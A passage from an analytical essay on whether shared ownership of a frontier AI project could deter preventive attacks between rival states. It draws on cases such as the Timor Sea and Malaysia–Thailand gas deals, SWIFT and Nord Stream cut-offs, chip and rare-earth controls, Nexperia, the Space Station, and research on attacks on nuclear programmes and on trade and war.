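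MacAskill's plan requires members to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI. A host that expected to be much stronger by then would gain by delaying negotiations. Malaysia and Thailand's rule for 2029 suggests keeping the old shares in force until everyone agrees on new ones. Delay would then no longer help the host, though it could still leave the treaty.

The shares could also change over time, as they did in the Timor Sea. If each side's share followed what it could get without the deal, the host would have less reason to leave. But the partner's share would then shrink as the host grew stronger, which is what the partner feared in the first place. Timor-Leste's share grew because its best alternative to the deal rested on international law, whereas in an AI project each side's best alternative would depend mostly on its chips, researchers and models.

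### Gas revenue and military strength

Dividing gas is also easier than dividing AI because gas revenue barely affects who would win a war. Thailand's half of the income doesn't help it take Malaysia's half, so neither state has to worry that sharing revenue now will weaken its position later. Powell's argument about power shifts therefore hardly applies. A share of frontier AI, by contrast, could affect who would win.

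Oil can have that effect when there is enough of it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, one of its complaints was that Kuwait was taking oil from a field under their shared border. If Iraq had kept Kuwait, it would have controlled about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves and the revenue from them. No one has proved that any of the four zones holds reserves on that scale.

A gas partnership can also measure what it is dividing, because the gas goes through a meter and has a price. An AI project could pay its partner 40 percent of its sales, but that payment might not cover its most important uses. If the host used a model to plan military operations or design a better model, there would be no sale to share. The partner would need to know how the host was using the system, and its accountants could not learn that from the revenue figures.

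A gas field loses value as it runs out. By 2018 the main field in the old Timor Sea joint zone was nearly exhausted, so Australia gave up little when it surrendered its remaining 10 percent share. A state hosting a shared AI project, however, would be asked to honour its partner's shares when they were worth far more than when it signed.

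## Shared systems used as weapons or attacked: payments, pipelines and chips

A host that no longer wanted to share an AI project could cut off its partner's access without touching the partner's shares. Governments have similarly cut off access to bank payments, gas and computer chips. Companies built these systems because trade was profitable, and countries that distrusted each other came to depend on the same networks and factories.

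### How a hub gives a state power

Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million links, while connecting each to a central exchange takes 11,000. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that such savings concentrate global networks in a few hubs, and that newcomers then join the hub everyone else already uses. A state with legal or physical control over a hub can watch everyone who uses it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call using a network in either way weaponized interdependence.

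The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States had few legal ways to make American internet companies cut off other countries, and it wanted the internet to stay open. It spied through those companies on a huge scale but mostly did not cut countries off.

### SWIFT: watching banks and cutting them off

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. They made SWIFT a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels, away from the rivalry between New York and London. This prevented any single bank from controlling SWIFT but gave it less protection from governments.

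In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly searched the records for several years to trace terrorist money. European politicians protested when they found out, but their governments quietly accepted the programme as long as Washington shared the results.

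Cutting Iran off from SWIFT took pressure from both the United States and the European Union. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks, and in March the EU banned the service. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran mainly demanded an end to sanctions, and the deal reconnected its banks. After President Trump left the deal in 2018, the EU wanted Iran to stay connected, but SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian banks again under the threat of American sanctions. European governments had legal authority over SWIFT's headquarters but could not protect its Iranian users from the more powerful United States.

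When Western politicians discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia began to build its own messaging system. The EU disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It spared Sberbank and Gazprombank at first, because Europeans were still paying for Russian energy through them. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but the war continued. Membership of the SWIFT cooperative did not protect the Russian banks from disconnection, nor did having a Russian executive on its board since 2015.

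### Nord Stream

The Nord Stream 1 pipeline runs under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Its operating company had one Russian owner and four European ones.

| Owner | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gazprom | Russia | 51% |
| Wintershall Dea | Germany | 15.5% |
| E.ON | Germany | 15.5% |
| Gasunie | Netherlands | 9% |
| Engie | France | 9% |

Gazprom owned all of the neighbouring Nord Stream 2. Five European companies had planned to buy into it, but Poland's competition authority objected, so they lent money to build it instead. Germany suspended its approval of the pipeline two days before the invasion of Ukraine, and it never entered service.

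In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas. Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 to about 40 percent of capacity in June 2022 and about 20 percent in July, then stopped it at the end of August. It blamed faulty turbines and an oil leak, which the German government called a pretext. Gazprom's stake in the pipeline did not stop it from doing this, partly because the shortage raised the price of the gas it was still selling elsewhere. The pipeline's European co-owners could do little because they had no control over the gas supply. Germany found other suppliers and continued to arm Ukraine.

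On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipes near the Danish island of Bornholm. Denmark and Sweden later closed their investigations. German prosecutors say samples from a hired yacht, the Andromeda, contained traces of underwater explosives, according to DC News' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*. They accuse Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer, of leading the team that planted the bombs. They also say the team acted for unidentified Ukrainian state entities, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?* Kuznietsov and the Ukrainian government both deny involvement.

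His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026 and should run until February, according to Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*. On 27 October the judges rejected his lawyers' request to end it, according to AP's *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). The lawyers had argued that military secrecy prevented him from defending himself. They also argue that the pipelines were legitimate targets because they served Russia's war. A Polish judge used similar reasoning in October 2025 when he refused to extradite another suspect, according to Jauns.lv's *Vācijas tiesa atsakās izbeigt prāvu pret "Nord Stream" spridzināšanā apsūdzēto ukraini*.

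If the prosecutors are right, the attackers had no stake in the pipeline and good reason to dislike it. Nord Stream tied Russia and Germany together and made them less dependent on Ukraine, because Russian gas could reach Germany without passing through the Ukrainian pipelines that earned fees for Kyiv. The attackers would have risked angering Germany, one of Ukraine's most important supporters. But the pipeline was carrying no gas by then, so destroying it did not immediately reduce Germany's supply, and Germany has continued to support Ukraine while prosecuting the suspects.

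The older pipelines across Ukraine, by contrast, mostly kept working because both governments needed the money. Russia went on sending gas through them, and paying Ukraine to carry it, until the contract expired at the end of 2024, almost three years into the invasion. Their shared interest in the gas trade had not prevented the war, however. A shared AI project might likewise fail to prevent a war between its owners and still survive it.

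### Chips against rare earths

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also bind many foreign companies, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software. This is a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, and China has been working to escape it. The US ban on sales to the Chinese company ZTE in 2018 had already pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies have also bought chips before new rules took effect or obtained them on an underground market, according to RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition*.

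China has its own chokepoint in the rare earth metals it refines. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of them in response to new American tariffs. *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (Chatham House, 2025) explains that the seven include dysprosium, which protects the electric motors in F-35 fighter jets from heat, and yttrium, which jet engines need. Beijing announced broader controls that October, and President Trump threatened more tariffs, but at the end of the month the two countries agreed to a one-year truce on rare earths. *The US-China rare earths deal shows the importance of critical materials* (Nguyen-Tien and Harper, 2025) treats the truce as a sign of how much power these metals now give China.

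Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), economists at the Andersen Institute, conclude that the United States and China can now badly damage each other's economies and that this keeps both from going further. The restraint may not last, because each is trying to end its dependence on the other. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects American chip controls to outlast China's hold over rare earths. If he is right, China has a reason to use its leverage while it still works. A government that expects its military strength to decline has a similar reason to attack early.

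### Nexperia: one company in two halves

Nexperia, a Dutch company that the Chinese company Wingtech bought in 2018, makes simple chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. Its European factories made the silicon wafers that carry the circuits, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut up and packaged most of them, so neither the factories nor the plant could supply customers alone.

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, on its list of restricted companies. American officials later warned the Dutch government of further trouble unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took the power to overrule Nexperia's decisions, saying he feared for Europe's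 supply of chips. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put an independent administrator in charge of Wingtech's shares, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but no longer controlled it.

China responded by blocking exports from the Dongguan plant, which had handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments. Honda halted production of some cars, and other carmakers searched for substitutes. China lifted the ban after Trump met President Xi in late October, and in November the Dutch minister gave up his powers as a gesture of goodwill. By using its control over the half of the company in China, the Chinese government had forced a European government to retreat within two months.

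Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's orders stayed in force. In February 2026 the court upheld Zhang's suspension and ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia's Chinese arm said the Dutch headquarters had interrupted its wafer supply, and the headquarters said the Chinese arm was ignoring instructions. In May Wingtech announced it would seek about $8 billion from the Dutch state through arbitration (IO+, *Chip dispute escalates*, 2026). In September a court in Dongguan froze about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia's side (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026).

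The Dutch court put new restrictions on Wingtech in mid-November 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials the court appointed to run Nexperia will look for buyers for a minority or majority stake. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest.

Nexperia is already splitting in practice. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese arm started looking for other sources of wafers at the end of 2025 and had rebuilt much of its supply chain by September 2026. In 2025 the two halves depended on each other enough that each side could do real damage, but the Chinese half took only about a year to find a substitute. Nexperia's chips are old and simple, and finding a substitute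 for the most advanced chips would take much longer.

### Why the Space Station kept going

The International Space Station has a Russian part and an American part, and neither was built to fly alone. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the Russian part's electricity. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to run the two parts.

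Between 2011 and 2020 the United States had no spacecraft of its own that could carry people, so it paid Russia for seats. It kept doing so after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, though NASA cut most other contact with Russia. Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, joked that the Americans could use a trampoline to reach the International Space Station. In 2022, as head of Russia's space agency, he suggested that sanctions might cause the station to fall out of orbit. He lost that job in July, the same month the two agencies agreed to swap seats without payment.

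In July 2026 Russia agreed to operate the International Space Station until 2030, two years longer than it had promised, and to continue the seat swaps, as *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* reports. In November a NASA spokesman described the swaps as insurance against a faulty spacecraft, a medical problem or an emergency aboard, according to Profile's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026).

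The International Space Station differs from SWIFT and Nord Stream because a government that cut the other off would quickly lose the station, with its own people aboard. Neither the United States nor Russia could build the missing half before the station wore out. The first module of Russia's own replacement is not due to launch until 2028. The station also adds little to military power, so neither side fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage from it.

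The United States also bought Russian rocket engines, some of which launched its military satellites. After 2014 Congress restricted the use of those engines for military launches and paid for an American replacement, and in March 2022 Russia stopped selling them. The two countries ended this dependence, which affected their military strength, but kept depending on each other for the International Space Station, which mostly served science. Frontier AI would be more like the engines because it would affect military strength.

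The two agencies depend on each other but still don't trust each other's judgement. They disagree about how dangerous the air leaks in the Russian part of the station are. In June 2026, five of its seven crew members had to shelter in an American capsule while the other two prepared for repairs. But both agencies know that a leak threatens their own crew, so they have reason to keep talking.

The station's partners also left China out, and a 2011 American law bars NASA from working with China in most cases. China has built its own station. As with Intelsat and the Soviet Union, sharing among the members did not stop the excluded rival from building a separate system.

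### When dependence restrains and when it invites pressure

Farrell and Newman argue that large hubs tend to grow larger, so one-sided dependence can last for decades, though they accept that it can end if the controlling state abuses its position. They think the danger to American power would come mainly from allies in Europe, which are most able to build alternatives. They wrote partly in answer to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that networks have many possible hubs and that one-sided dependence tends to even out over time. Nye also thought that "entanglement" discourages cyberattacks, because an attacker may damage systems it relies on. This is nearly the shared-stake argument, applied to trade in general.

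China's use of rare earths partly supports each side of the argument. Dependence did become more mutual, as Keohane and Nye expected, but only because Beijing also learned to use a chokepoint. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay by Farrell, describes the United States as beginning to experience its own methods.

Suppose that when a link is broken, each side loses 10 a month until it finds a replacement. If the host needs three months and the partner two years, the host loses 30 and the partner 240, so the host can make demands. If both need two years, each loses 240, and neither can easily threaten the other. Leverage therefore depends on how long each side would take to replace the other, which can change even if the shares don't. Each threat also gives its target a reason to shorten that time, as China did with chips and the Chinese half of Nexperia did with wafers.

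Some writers think this balance can keep the peace much as nuclear weapons do. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, claimed that Trump drew back from new tariffs because mutual dependence can restrain conflict as effectively as provoke it. Asialink's *Managing Sino-American interdependence* makes a similar case but admits that a mistake would do less damage than in a nuclear crisis. That weakens the restraint, because a government might risk a trade war even if it would never risk a nuclear one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the Cold War offers little guidance, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded too little to hurt each other this way.

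These writers mostly explain why governments hold back in economic disputes, but economic leverage could also affect the risk of preventive attack. A government that could slow a rival's AI project by withholding metals or machine parts would have less need to bomb it. It could also lift an export ban later, but could not undo a missile strike. If China lost its hold over rare earths, it would have fewer ways short of sabotage to oppose an American project.

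### Who could cut off a partner in an AI project

A joint AI project would have several hubs, and most of them would probably be in the host country or under its law.

| What the partner uses | Who could cut it off | What the partner would have left |
|---|---|---|
| A model it reaches over the internet | The host, or the company running the model | Nothing |
| A copy of the model in its own data centre | Nobody at once, though the host could stop sending updates | A working model that falls behind |
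| Computing power in the host's country | The host | Whatever it has at home |
| Chips on its own soil | Suppliers of spare parts and new chips | Several years of use, unless the chips have remote locks |
| Dividends | Governments with power over the banks that pay them | A legal claim |

If the project paid in dollars, Washington could stop even dividends, which look the safest of these, without touching a partner's shares or calling the move a seizure. The money would usually pass through American banks, so Washington could freeze the partner's income by sanctioning its bank. SWIFT's experience in 2018 suggests that moving the company's headquarters to Switzerland or Singapore would give limited protection.

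The host could also watch its partner. If Chinese laboratories and ministries ran their questions through a model on American computers, American intelligence could learn what they were designing and where they were stuck. Hardware that keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it would give the partner some protection, but the partner would have to trust whoever made the hardware. The partner could instead run a copy of the model at home, but the host would then have to hand over the weights. Giving the partner access through the internet may therefore leave the host with more power over the partner than giving no access.

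An AI project could copy the Space Station by making each side's contribution useless without the other's. One country might make a component that the project needs every week, while the other hosts the project and trains the models. This dependence would last only until one side could replace the other's contribution, and the AI they built together might help the host do that. Unlike a space agency trying to replace half a space station, the host could work in secret, so its partner might not know it had lost its leverage until the host stopped cooperating.

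### Attacks from outsiders

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Physical security at such sites is designed to stop intruders, not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon would not comment on the claim.

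Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and disrupted several large banks. The data centres were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers had lost data permanently.

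The Emirates had not attacked Iran, but data centres there were in danger because they belonged to an American company and were within range of Iranian drones. A joint AI project would likewise be exposed to the enemies of all its owners. In a war with the United States, Iran might target a jointly owned American and Chinese data centre in the Gulf, even though Iran has good relations with China.

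Joint ownership could deter some of these attacks, because few countries would want to anger Washington and Beijing at once. Iran, for example, might hesitate to destroy Chinese property. This protection is weaker if the attacker can hide, as the Nord Stream bombers did for months, or if the owners need the attacker's help more than they need the project. It is weakest against a state that was not offered a share and expects the owners to use their joint AI to dominate it. Such a state might fear an American and Chinese partnership more than it had feared either country alone.

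Keeping copies of the model in several places would make an attack less useful, because the owners could keep using it elsewhere, as Amazon's customers with copies in other regions could. The extra copies would also give thieves, including states that had decided not to bomb the project, more places to steal the model from.

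## Evidence from many cases: attacks on nuclear programmes, and trade and war

Suez, Nord Stream and the Iranian enrichment talks are well known partly because they ended badly, and the coal and steel pool partly because it ended well, so these cases can show how a shared stake works or fails but not how often it does either. Researchers have used larger samples to study two related questions: what leads states to attack a rival's nuclear programme, and whether countries that trade with or invest in each other fight less.

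### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest comparison to a preventive attack on an AI project. Fuhrmann and Kreps (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2010) collected all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons.

The number of attacks on nuclear programmes depends on what counts as one. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 between 1942 and 2007. Most happened during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water. According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), only two came in peacetime, Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. *Attacks on Nuclear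 Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a Belfer Center policy brief, counts only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear sites: those two and the Norwegian one.

Covert attacks are more common than open ones. Horschig's (2024) replication data for an article on preventive attacks cover 1942 to 2023 and include assassinations, sabotage and cyber weapons. She finds that attacks have become more frequent and that assassination is the most common method. Other governments have mostly responded verbally, and their response depends on whether the victim complains. An attacker that expects this has little reason to think it would lose its ownership stake over secret sabotage.

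Governments have also planned attacks that they did not carry out. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several.

| Who considered an attack | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Officials considered tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but thought the military cost too high |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
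| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | The two governments reached a deal, which later collapsed |

Would-be attackers often looked for a partner. Israel suggested to Iran in 1977 that they strike Iraq together, India wanted Israeli help against Pakistan, and Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help against Israel's Dimona plant after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. None of these joint attacks took place. Giving a stake in frontier AI to a state whose help an attacker needed could therefore prevent some attacks. That would not help much between the United States and China, because either could attack the other's data centres alone.

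### What makes an attack more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things made a state more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme: past violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and foreign policy interests that differed from the target's. In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran the original code and data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, almost three times its standard error. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the list of cases is complete or the model is suitable.

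An ownership stake can't undo a past war or change a rival's system of government, though it might bring the two countries' interests a little closer. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests still differ. An American attack on a Chinese project would fit all three conditions, and a Chinese attack on an American project would fit two.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of international condemnation did not seem to matter either. States accepted severe consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. If governments treated AI the same way, the prospect of losing a dividend would probably not stop them from attacking, since that loss would usually hurt less than retaliation. The earlier trust table shows the same result when the partner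 fears domination much more than it values money.

The evidence from individual decisions looks less clear-cut. Fuhrmann reports that the prospect of severe military consequences helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". With so few attacks, a statistical test can easily miss a real effect. Leaders who dropped the idea of an attack at an early stage may also have left no record of considering it, so the data could omit the governments most deterred by the likely consequences.

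In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other openly. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the following year, which fits their theory. The American case fits less well, because the United States joined the bombing after decades of hostility and occasional clashes but no full-scale war.

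Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger, because a smaller shift in power can then make bargaining fail. Powell's formula gives a similar result if fighting a weak enemy destroys less. A war that destroys 5 percent of the prize becomes worthwhile after a shift of just over 5 percentage points, whereas one that destroys 20 percent requires a shift of 25 points. Israel risked much less by bombing Syria's reactor than the United States or China would risk by bombing the other's data centres. The nuclear record may therefore overstate the danger of open attack between them, though it provides less evidence about sabotage.

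*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can see a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Without a deal, the state attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It may wait too long, or attack because it wrongly believes the rival is close. A partner with staff inside an AI project would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also know when to attack if the project were about to succeed.

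### What the attacks achieved

*Attacking the Atom* concludes that peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programmes modestly. Wartime strikes did less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The strikes that worked came well before the target was close to building a nuclear weapon, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. The cautious state in Bas and Coe's model, which waits until the danger seems imminent, may therefore attack too late to achieve much.

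Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most disputed case. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She argues that Iraq had intended the reactor to build expertise rather than to make plutonium for weapons. France had supplied Osirak and international inspectors had access to it, but Fuhrmann notes that this did not reassure Israel.

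Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. An attack may persuade a country with little nuclear infrastructure to give up, while a country that already has the technology can rebuild and has a new reason to want a deterrent. This hypothesis rests on very few cases, but events in Iran since the strikes that began in 2025 are broadly consistent with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that air attacks can delay a nuclear programme but can't end it. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) reports that prominent figures in the Iranian regime have called for building a bomb.

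The leading AI projects resemble advanced nuclear programmes more than early ones. A missile strike could destroy a data centre, but the developers would still have their staff and probably copies of their models. They would also have an obvious argument for moving the work into a secret military project. A government that expected this would have less reason to strike, whether or not it owned shares, but it might strike anyway if it believed a few months' delay would decide the race.

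### Investment, trade and peace

Shares in a foreign AI company are a form of foreign investment, and researchers have long argued over whether economic ties prevent war. One of the best-known studies, Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), compared pairs of countries in the decades after 1950 to see which had militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. Earlier studies had found that democracies rarely fight one another. In Gartzke's analysis, the effect of democracy disappeared once he accounted for economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign policy interests.

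He offers a separate explanation for each. Rich economies depend on skills and finance, which an invader can't easily seize, so there is less to gain from conquering them. Governments that want similar things have less to fight about. Open markets let a government show that it is serious without fighting, because threatening war drives away investors, and a leader who accepts that loss is more believable.

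The explanation about markets partly supports Bostrom's plan. If a government threatened a listed AI company in which its own citizens held shares, those shares would fall, and the loss would show that the threat was serious. Rivals might then reach a settlement before anyone attacked. But secret sabotage sends no such signal. Gartzke's argument about conquest also has little bearing here, because a preventive attacker can succeed by destroying a project without capturing anything. He also found that development makes neighbours less likely to fight but helps rich states use force further from home.

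Allan Dafoe's *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) re-examined Gartzke's analysis and argued that the result for democracy depended on faulty choices of sample and statistical controls. When Dafoe changed them, democracy was again associated with peace. His criticism makes Gartzke's larger claim, that capitalism explains the democratic peace, much less secure, though it does not show that markets are irrelevant.

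Studies of trade disagree even more. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that pairs of countries with very close trade ties before the Second World War were more likely to have disputes. Peace also affects trade, since governments tend to trade less with countries they expect to fight. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) also estimated both effects, with different controls for distance and size, and found that trade did promote peace.

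Most of the events in these studies are minor disputes between countries without nuclear weapons. Great powers have rarely fought each other directly since 1945, so researchers draw conclusions about them mainly by assuming that they behave like smaller states.

### Expected trade

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a reason why the studies disagree. Copeland, a political scientist, thinks both sides measure the wrong thing when they look at current trade between two countries. A state that depends on trade will usually keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, the same dependence can push it towards war, because it expects to become poorer and weaker.

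The reasoning fits into one line. Let p be the chance that trade continues, B the yearly gain from trade compared with self-sufficiency, and C the yearly loss if others cut it off after its industries have come to rely on trade. The expected value of relying on trade is then

pB − (1 − p)C

Suppose B is 10 and C is 15. The expected value is 7.5 if the chance of continued trade is 90 percent, and −2.5 if it is 50 percent. Current trade may be the same in both cases, so measuring only its volume would not distinguish them.

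Germany went to war in 1914 with countries it traded with heavily, which seems to contradict the idea that trade prevents war. Copeland argues that German leaders had come to fear that other empires would close their markets and sources of iron and oil. Germany needed imported raw materials and foreign markets, but the United States, Russia and France had raised tariffs, and British politicians were campaigning to favour trade within their empire. The fear of losing trade, together with the expected growth of Russian power, made a war in 1914 look better to German leaders than a later one.

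Some evidence counts against this reading. Britain still had free trade in 1914, and in June of that year British and German negotiators initialled an agreement on the Baghdad Railway, one of their main economic quarrels. In the documents from the July crisis, German officials also wrote much more about Russia's army and Austria's position than about tariffs. Trade may have added to German pessimism without being the main reason for war.

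Copeland's argument is stronger for Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. During the 1930s, American tariffs and British imperial preferences had limited its exports, and some Japanese leaders concluded that the country needed its own economic bloc. The United States ended its trade treaty with Japan in January 1940 and restricted exports of scrap metal and aviation fuel later that year. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped the oil shipments. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years and would grow weaker each month. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December and moved to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

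Japan lost its oil imports largely because it was conquering its neighbours, so its pessimism about future trade was partly its own fault. Even so, the embargo meant that Japan no longer had this trade to lose by going to war. Copeland also describes how a supplier that fears a buyer's growing strength may restrict trade, which makes the buyer more hostile and seems to confirm the supplier's fear. American limits on chip sales to China could have this effect, whatever the two governments agreed about AI safety.

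Copeland's theory is more relevant to shared ownership than the studies of trade volumes because a stake is mostly a claim on future payments. Adding dependence to the earlier trust model shows its effect. Suppose a partner still holds a 20 percent share of a prize worth 100, fears a loss of 100 if the host turns aggressive, and would lose 20 by attacking. It has now also closed its own AI project and would lose another 50 if the host cut off its access.

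| Situation | Trust the partner needs to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| It does not depend on the project | 0.67 |
| It depends on the project, and attacking would destroy its access | 0.47 |
| It depends on the project, but could take what it needs by force | 0.76 |

In the second row, dependence discourages an attack because the attacker would lose 50, the same as a victim of a cut-off. Japan's situation resembled the third row, since it hoped to replace American oil with Dutch oil. A partner that could seize a data centre and a working copy of the model would be in a similar position. Placing usable assets abroad protects partners against the host, but it also creates this risk.

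The extra restraint in the second row disappears once the host has cut the partner off. MacAskill's plan would end AI-related trade with countries that lose their good standing. The threat might persuade a country to comply, but carrying it out would remove one of the country's reasons not to attack. A host that wanted to punish a partner safely would have to cut access in stages and offer a credible way to regain it.

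### Friendly states share more

Any comparison between states that share projects and states that don't has a selection problem, because friendly states are the most likely to share. Imagine 1,000 pairs of states, 800 friendly and 200 hostile. Half of the friendly pairs share a project, but only 10 of the hostile pairs do. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent in a friendly pair and 20 percent in a hostile one, whether or not the pair shares a project.

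There would be about 6 attacks among the 410 pairs that share, a rate of 1.5 percent, and about 42 among the other 590, a rate of 7.1 percent. Sharing would appear to cut the risk by almost four-fifths even though it had no effect. The same problem applies to Urenco and Intelsat, because their main members were allies.

Comparing only hostile pairs would avoid the problem, but it would leave just 10 pairs that share. The chance of seeing no attacks among them would be 35 percent if sharing halved their risk of attack from 20 to 10 percent, and 11 percent if sharing had no effect. Even seeing no attacks would therefore favour a halved risk over no effect by only about three to one.

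The bias can also run the other way, making sharing look useless or even harmful when it had lowered a very high risk. Diplomats proposed a consortium for Iran because an attack already seemed possible, so a sample of such proposals would contain unusually dangerous pairs of states. Statisticians can adjust for past wars and alliances, but they can't observe how frightened each government was.

The nuclear data have the same weakness, because most pairs of states in any list are friendly or indifferent, and their peaceful behaviour is weak evidence of how a stake would affect enemies. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly, Fuhrmann argues, because the two countries had not fought a major war. He considers an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s unthinkable.

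No two nuclear-armed rivals are known to have jointly owned a technology that could decide a war between them. The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear weapons designs since 1958, but as close allies. The Soviet Union and China are a closer parallel. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build an atomic bomb, but it broke the agreement in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. China tested its first bomb in 1964. During the border fighting of 1969, according to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites. It had helped start some of those sites, but because it had already withdrawn its help, it could no longer threaten to do so.
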